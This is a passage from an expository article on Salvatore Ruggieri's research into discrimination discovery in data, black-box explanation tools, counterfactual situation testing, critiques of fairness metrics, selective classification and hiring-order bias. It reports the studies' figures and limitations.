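In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (2013), Romei, Ruggieri and Turini applied the method to 3,790 proposals for Italian research grants. They had presented preliminary results in 2012. The ministry of research had issued the call for proposals from young scientists in 2008. The call had two programmes, one for applicants without tenure aged up to 33 and one for applicants with tenure aged up to 39. Reviewers scored each proposal on four criteria, and only applicants whose proposals got full marks on all four were interviewed.

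Very few proposals passed the review. In the programme for untenured applicants, 31 of 923 women passed (3.4%) and 43 of 881 men (4.9%). In the tenured programme, 31 of 792 women passed (3.9%) and 100 of 1,194 men (8.4%). The size of the gap again depends on the measure, since tenured women were only 1.05 times as likely as men to fail but less than half as likely to pass.

Romei and colleagues first ran a conventional regression to estimate the effect of gender while holding constant other recorded factors, including age, number of publications, research area and costs. Among tenured applicants, a woman's odds of passing (her chance of passing divided by her chance of failing) were 0.42 times those of a comparable man, a result significant at the 99% level. The figure for untenured applicants was 0.72, which was not significant.

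They then compared each woman whose proposal had failed with the eight most similar women and eight most similar men. At a threshold of 0.10, the method labelled 26% of these women in the untenured programme and 38% in the tenured one. The most accurate decision tree describing the tenured cases had 4,645 leaves, too many for a legal expert to check. Romei and his co-authors therefore picked four short rules from the ten best classifiers and ran a separate regression on the proposals each rule covered.

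| Context | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women's odds relative to men's | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untenured, life sciences, at least two young researchers to hire, few publications with many co-authors | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Tenured, physical and analytical chemistry, aged up to 35, large budget | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Untenured, high costs for both young and established researchers | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 0.42 | Not significant |
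| Tenured, aged up to 32, requesting at least €310,000 | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 0.30 | 99% |

They suggested that reviewers in the life sciences had relied on a stereotype when they could not judge an applicant's own contribution to papers with many authors. They found a possible lawful explanation for the third context, in which women planned to spend relatively more on established researchers, although the call was meant to support young ones.

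The fourth context is the most convincing because it is by far the largest. The life sciences result is based on two successful proposals. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the 33 proposals, both would have gone to men about 5% of the time. Romei and colleagues also tested each context on the same proposals in which they had found it, so the confidence levels in the table are too favourable. This is the same problem as the oversearching in Ruggieri's later work on feature selection.

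The data also contained no independent measure of a proposal's quality, and the number of publications is only a rough guide to an applicant's record. The study therefore could not show that reviewers' attitudes to women caused the gap among tenured applicants, although the gap is well established and the recorded factors do not explain it.

### Who came first

Ruggieri writes on his University of Pisa profile that from 2008 he introduced the use of data mining to discover and prevent discrimination against legally protected groups in automated decisions. He adds that the field grew under the name "Fairness in AI".

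Research on discrimination itself is much older. Gary Becker published *The Economics of Discrimination* in 1957, and economists later distinguished discrimination out of dislike from "statistical" discrimination, in which an employer or lender judges individuals by the average of their group. They mostly used regression to test for discrimination they already suspected. The 2010 article applied the distinction to the repayment records of 827 bank clients. Among clients in high-crime districts who had a loan of 30 to 42 months and no credit card, older people had trouble repaying 6.17 times as often as the group as a whole, though this figure is again based on two or three people. A bank that used this pattern as a lending rule would be practising statistical discrimination.

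The work also had precedents in computer science. In a 2003 tutorial, Chris Clifton had warned that data mining could produce classifiers that discriminated by race in home loans. In 2001 Jan Rauch and Milan Šimůnek had analysed loan data with a system that could search for rules whose confidence exceeded the average in a context by a given proportion. Ruggieri and colleagues acknowledged that this is equivalent to setting a threshold for extended lift, their own measure. They added the legal purpose, the search across combinations of protected attributes, and the theorems for attributes missing from the data. In 2010 they claimed to be the first to use data mining to discover discrimination, and the earlier work they cite is consistent with that claim. Ruggieri shares the credit equally with Pedreschi and Turini.

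The claim to have introduced prevention is weaker. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, at Eindhoven University of Technology, published a method for training classifiers on altered data in 2009, the same year the Pisa group proposed correcting the confidence of discriminatory rules. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) traced "discrimination-aware classification" to their own earlier papers. They measured discrimination by subtracting one group's success rate from the other's, so if four of five men and two of five women get a job, discrimination is 40%. To reduce it, they changed some labels in the training data, gave records different weights, or duplicated some records and dropped others. They too found that deleting the protected attribute was not always enough, and called this the "redlining effect".

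The two groups were soon working together. In *Big data mining, fairness and privacy*, Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues (2011) set out a joint research agenda with specialists in law and data privacy. Ruggieri was meanwhile coordinating the ENFORCE project on privacy and discrimination, and in 2014 he and Andrea Romei published a survey of discrimination research across several disciplines. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini (2016) argued that an algorithm alone would not persuade lawyers, regulators and civil rights groups. An analyst also had to choose the threshold with reference to the law, examine the records behind each rule, and test whether a lawful reason could explain the difference.

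## Explanations, causes and the limits of fairness tools

An analyst can look for discrimination in past decisions without knowing how a bank or ministry made them. But a customer refused a loan by a black-box model usually wants to know why, and the model's workings do not show the reason. In the late 2010s Ruggieri began to study explanations with Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and the senior members of the KDD Lab. Their 2019 paper *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* sorted methods by whether they explain a whole model or a single decision, and by whether they use knowledge of the model's internals.

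### A small tree around one decision

The group's own method explains one decision at a time. It treats the model as something to put cases to and get answers from. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2019), in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black Box Decision Making*, described a procedure with four steps:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines examples, invents a set of cases similar to the one in question.
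2. The black-box model classifies the invented cases.
3. The method grows a decision tree that reproduces the model's answers on them.
4. The path that the original case takes through the tree gives the reason for the decision. Paths that lead to the other outcome show what would have to change, and the method prefers those that need the fewest changes.

Suppose a model refuses a loan to a man of 22 with an income of 800 and no car. The reason found in the tree might be "aged 25 or under, male, and income of 900 or less". One path to approval might differ only in requiring an income above 900, which gives him something to aim for. Another might differ only in requiring the applicant to be a woman, which is no use to him but would alert an auditor to possible sex discrimination.

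The explanation is only as good as the tree's *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the tree agrees with the model. In the 2019 experiments, the trees imitated the models more accurately than existing methods did. But the invented cases are partly random, so two runs could produce different explanations for the same decision. A revised version published in 2024 generates several sets of cases, grows a tree from each and merges the trees into one. Users can also rule out impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

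### Asking questions of a tree

Ruggieri, Laura State and Turini then built REASONX, a tool that lets users query such a tree. They introduced it to a general audience in *Reason to explain* (2023) and described it more fully three years later.

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give the example of a cup of water in a heated room. A decision tree classifies the water as liquid if the room's temperature, T1, plus the warmth added by a heater, T2, is between 0 and 100 degrees. Most explanation tools need both values. If T1 is −10 and T2 is 20, they can report that the sum is between 0 and 100. REASONX can also answer when only T1 is known. Substituting −10 into the condition shows that the tree classifies the water as liquid if T2 is between 10 and 110.

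This works because each path through a tree is a list of linear inequalities, and the whole tree is a set of alternative lists. Facts about the case and background knowledge take the same form. A loan applicant could require that age not fall and that income rise by at most 200, then ask for the nearest case that the tree would approve. The answer is also a set of inequalities, so the applicant can use it in the next question.

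Users write their questions in Python, and a constraint logic program interprets them using rules that closely follow the formal definition of the query language. State and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to see that the tool computes what the definition requires, whereas conventional code usually needs a separate proof.

Ruggieri and his co-authors compared REASONX with 16 other methods and found it the only one that handled both incomplete cases and several models at once, though they chose the criteria themselves. The tool still handles only linear conditions and tabular data. *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023) left non-linear conditions, images, text and user studies to future work.

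### Comparing applicants with their counterfactuals

An explanation can show that a model relies on income without showing why incomes differ. Ruggieri's 2011 version of situation testing has a similar limitation, because it compares a woman denied a bank loan with men who have the same salary and savings. If women earn less because employers have discriminated against them, a man with her salary may not be a fair comparison.

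Ruggieri and Jose Alvarez proposed an alternative in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) and extended it in a 2025 paper with the same title. Their method still compares the woman with similar women, but the men in the comparison are similar to her *counterfactual*, an estimate of what her record would have been if she had been a man.

The estimate comes from a causal model, a set of equations for how each attribute arises. In their invented loan data, A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

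```
salary  = U1 − (salary penalty) × A
balance = 0.3 × salary + U2 − (balance penalty) × A
```

U1 and U2 stand for everything else that affects a person's salary and account balance. The penalties vary from woman to woman and average $15,000 in salary and $1,200 in account balance. The method works out U1 and U2 from the woman's actual record, sets A to 0 and recalculates. In one example, a salary of $35,000 becomes $50,796, and a balance of $7,948 becomes $13,852.

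A better counterfactual record does not always change the outcome. The bank in the experiment approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The woman in the example scores $74,740 and her counterfactual scores $120,056, so the bank would refuse both. The method finds discrimination when the adjustment moves enough applicants above that threshold.

Alvarez and Ruggieri compared each of the 1,712 women in the data with 15 women and 15 men, and counted any higher refusal rate among the women as possible discrimination. Ordinary situation testing flagged 55 women. The counterfactual version flagged the same 55 and another 233. In these additional cases, the bank had refused 92% of the similar women and 99% of the similar men, so ordinary situation testing found no disadvantage. But the bank had refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals.

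The result was likely, since Alvarez and Ruggieri had built the penalties into the data and given the method the correct equations. They also applied the method to 21,790 real law school applicants, using their own admission rule based on grades and test scores.

| Applicants tested | Flagged by situation testing | Flagged by the counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Women seeking loans | 55 | 288 |
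| Non-white law school applicants | 33 | 256 |
| Women applying to law school | 77 | 78 |

For women applying to law school, the two methods found almost the same number of cases, and situation testing found more statistically significant ones (57 versus 43). How much the causal model adds therefore depends on how strongly group membership affects the other attributes.

Thousands of significance tests will produce some false alarms, as with the earlier tests on rules. The formula also gives a margin of error of zero when the bank has refused all 15 women and none of the 15 men, which overstates the certainty of such a small comparison.

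The comparison with neighbours can reveal unequal treatment that a test of *counterfactual fairness* would miss. Under this popular definition from 2017, a model is fair to someone if it gives them and their counterfactual the same decision. In one case, the model gave a woman and her male counterfactual the same decision, but it refused half of the group around her and nobody in the group around him.

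In real cases nobody knows the true equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri want the people involved in a dispute to agree on a causal model, and they accept that several models may fit the same data. They concede that looking for indirect discrimination where society is known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". Even if a test indicates discrimination, a bank may be able to justify using income.

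### "Can We Trust Fair-AI?"

By 2023 researchers had proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness and developed software to make classifiers satisfy them. In *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (2023), Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues argued that the field had focused too much on improving average scores. The paper is Ruggieri's most direct published statement on the research he helped to start.

Some of their objections concern the scores themselves. One definition of fairness requires equal approval rates for two groups, and another requires equal approval rates among those who deserve approval. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay a loan, a bank that approved exactly those people would meet the second definition and fail the first. Someone has to choose between the definitions on grounds other than mathematics. A bank also rarely has the information needed to apply the second definition,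 because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Their main example is a problem they call Yule's effect, after the statistician Udny Yule, who described it in 1903. A decision process can be fair on average and unfair in every context that matters. The following figures are invented:

| Branch | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 points |
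| Second | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | −20 points |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the bank's totals would find nothing wrong, but a woman at the first branch would still have a worse chance than a man there. The treatment of men at the second branch would not help her.

Conversely, the totals can show a gap even when each branch treats men and women alike, if more women apply to the stricter branch. Ruggieri and colleagues hold that whether to correct the gap depends on its cause. If place of residence is merely correlated with group membership, the comparison should be made within each place. But education may be a route by which group membership affects the decision, and controlling for it would then hide part of that effect. In practice, it can be hard to tell which role an attribute plays.

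They tested the argument on US census data, with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each racial group, they measured how far the share of its high earners that the classifier correctly identified fell below the share for the whole population. They then applied a standard correction, which gives each group its own decision threshold. The average gap fell from 0.258 to 0.119.

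The results differed by state. In Connecticut, Asians went from an advantage to a disadvantage. In Idaho, people classed as "other races" went from a disadvantage to a considerable advantage. Accuracy fell by as much as 10% in some states. When Ruggieri and colleagues corrected the classifier separately for five clusters of states with similar populations, the average gap fell a little further, to 0.105.

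The correction therefore did more good than harm by its own measure, and the example supports checking smaller contexts rather than leaving the classifier uncorrected. Some groups, such as Asians in Alaska, are probably small enough for chance to explain part of the change. The number of smaller contexts also grows quickly when an auditor controls for several attributes at once.

Ruggieri and colleagues recommended that designers involve the people affected by a system and combine fairness methods with explanations, human oversight and robustness tests. *Fair Enough?* (2023) cites their paper among recent research on hidden assumptions in automated fairness, and warns that such assumptions can lead to "overreliance and misplaced trust".

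### When a classifier should decline to decide

They also recommended letting a model pass difficult cases to a person. Ruggieri had been working on this with Andrea Pugnana, and *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the methods.

They distinguish two reasons to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, such as a loan applicant who falls almost exactly between the good and bad classes. Or it may be unlike anything the model has seen, such as a patient younger than any in a medical model's training data. More data of the same kind will not remove the first sort of doubt, but data on younger patients could remove the second.

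For ambiguous cases, a selective classifier adds a rule g to an ordinary classifier. The rule equals 1 if the classifier should answer and 0 if it should abstain. Two quantities describe the result:

```
coverage       = share of cases with g = 1
selective risk = average loss on the cases with g = 1
```

If every mistake counts equally, the selective risk is the error rate on the cases the classifier decides. A hospital might fix the highest error rate it can accept and maximise coverage. If it has enough doctors to review a fifth of cases, it can instead fix coverage at 80% and minimise the error rate. It would then rank a separate set of cases by the model's confidence and set the threshold so that the lowest fifth fall below it. A third approach assigns a penalty to each abstention and minimises the total penalty for errors and abstentions, but the right figure for an abstention is often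 hard to determine.

Abstaining can make a model more accurate and less fair at the same time. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 men and 20 on 100 women. It then declines the 20 least certain cases in each group, which include 8 of the mistakes on men but only 4 on women. Its overall error rate falls from 15% to 11.25%. The rate falls from 10% to 2.5% for men but stays at 20% for women, so the gap grows from 10 points to 17.5.

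This happens when the model is confident in its wrong predictions about one group, because its confidence then can't be used to identify the mistakes. *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* had already cited earlier research showing that standard methods could widen disparities in this way. It suggested designing classifiers to withhold the predictions most likely to be unfair.

Handing a case to a person does not guarantee a better decision either. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the human expert as a black box who may be inconsistent and whose time has a cost. In *learning to defer*, the system therefore estimates for each case whether the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

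### Hiring and policy

Human inconsistency is also central to Ruggieri's work on hiring. In *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri studied how the order of applications affects who is shortlisted. The conference version appeared in March 2025.

A screener who wants the best four candidates has to read every application, but one who wants four good enough candidates can stop after finding them and may never read an excellent application near the end of the pile. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a human-like screener whose judgement varies over time and compared it with a consistent algorithm. When the human-like screener looked for good enough candidates, the shortlist could meet a requirement for fairness between groups and still be unfair to individuals.

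For example, a screener might take the first two suitable women and the first two suitable men. The shortlist is balanced, but an equally suitable woman further down the list is left out because of her position. The study uses a simulation to show how this can happen, but does not establish how often it happens in real recruitment.

Ruggieri coordinated the Pisa unit of two European projects that supported much of this research. NoBIAS ran from 2020 to 2023 with a budget of €4 million and helped fund *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, REASONX and counterfactual situation testing. FINDHR, on discrimination in systems that recommend people for jobs, ran from 2022 to 2025 with a budget of €3.3 million. His University of Pisa publication list for December 2025 includes a paper on explaining to job applicants how a ranking could have come out differently.

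Ruggieri also wrote *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (2024) with 14 co-authors from NoBIAS, as a guide for researchers and practitioners who had trouble keeping up with the field. Ferrara, one of the co-authors, reprinted it in the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which calls for "lifecycle-wide bias governance", or managing bias at every stage from design to use. No title on Ruggieri's publication list, which runs to the end of 2025, concerns catastrophic risk from AI.

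His most specific legal argument is about people who belong to more than one protected group. According to Alvarez and Ruggieri, European Union law recognises *multiple* discrimination, which a non-white woman would have to show separately as a woman and as a non-white person. It does not recognise *intersectional* discrimination, which she suffers because of the combination of the two. In the law school data, 8 non-white women met both separate tests for discrimination, while 130 met a single test for the combination. Alvarez and Ruggieri took this as evidence that the law should recognise intersectional discrimination as a separate category.

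Another, simpler reading of their figures is that race accounts for most of the disadvantage faced by the 122 women who passed only the combined test. The average refusal rates were almost equal in the comparison by gender, at 96% and 94%, but were 93% and 23% in the comparison by race. Many of these women could therefore bring a claim on race alone, which is what lawyers already tend to advise.
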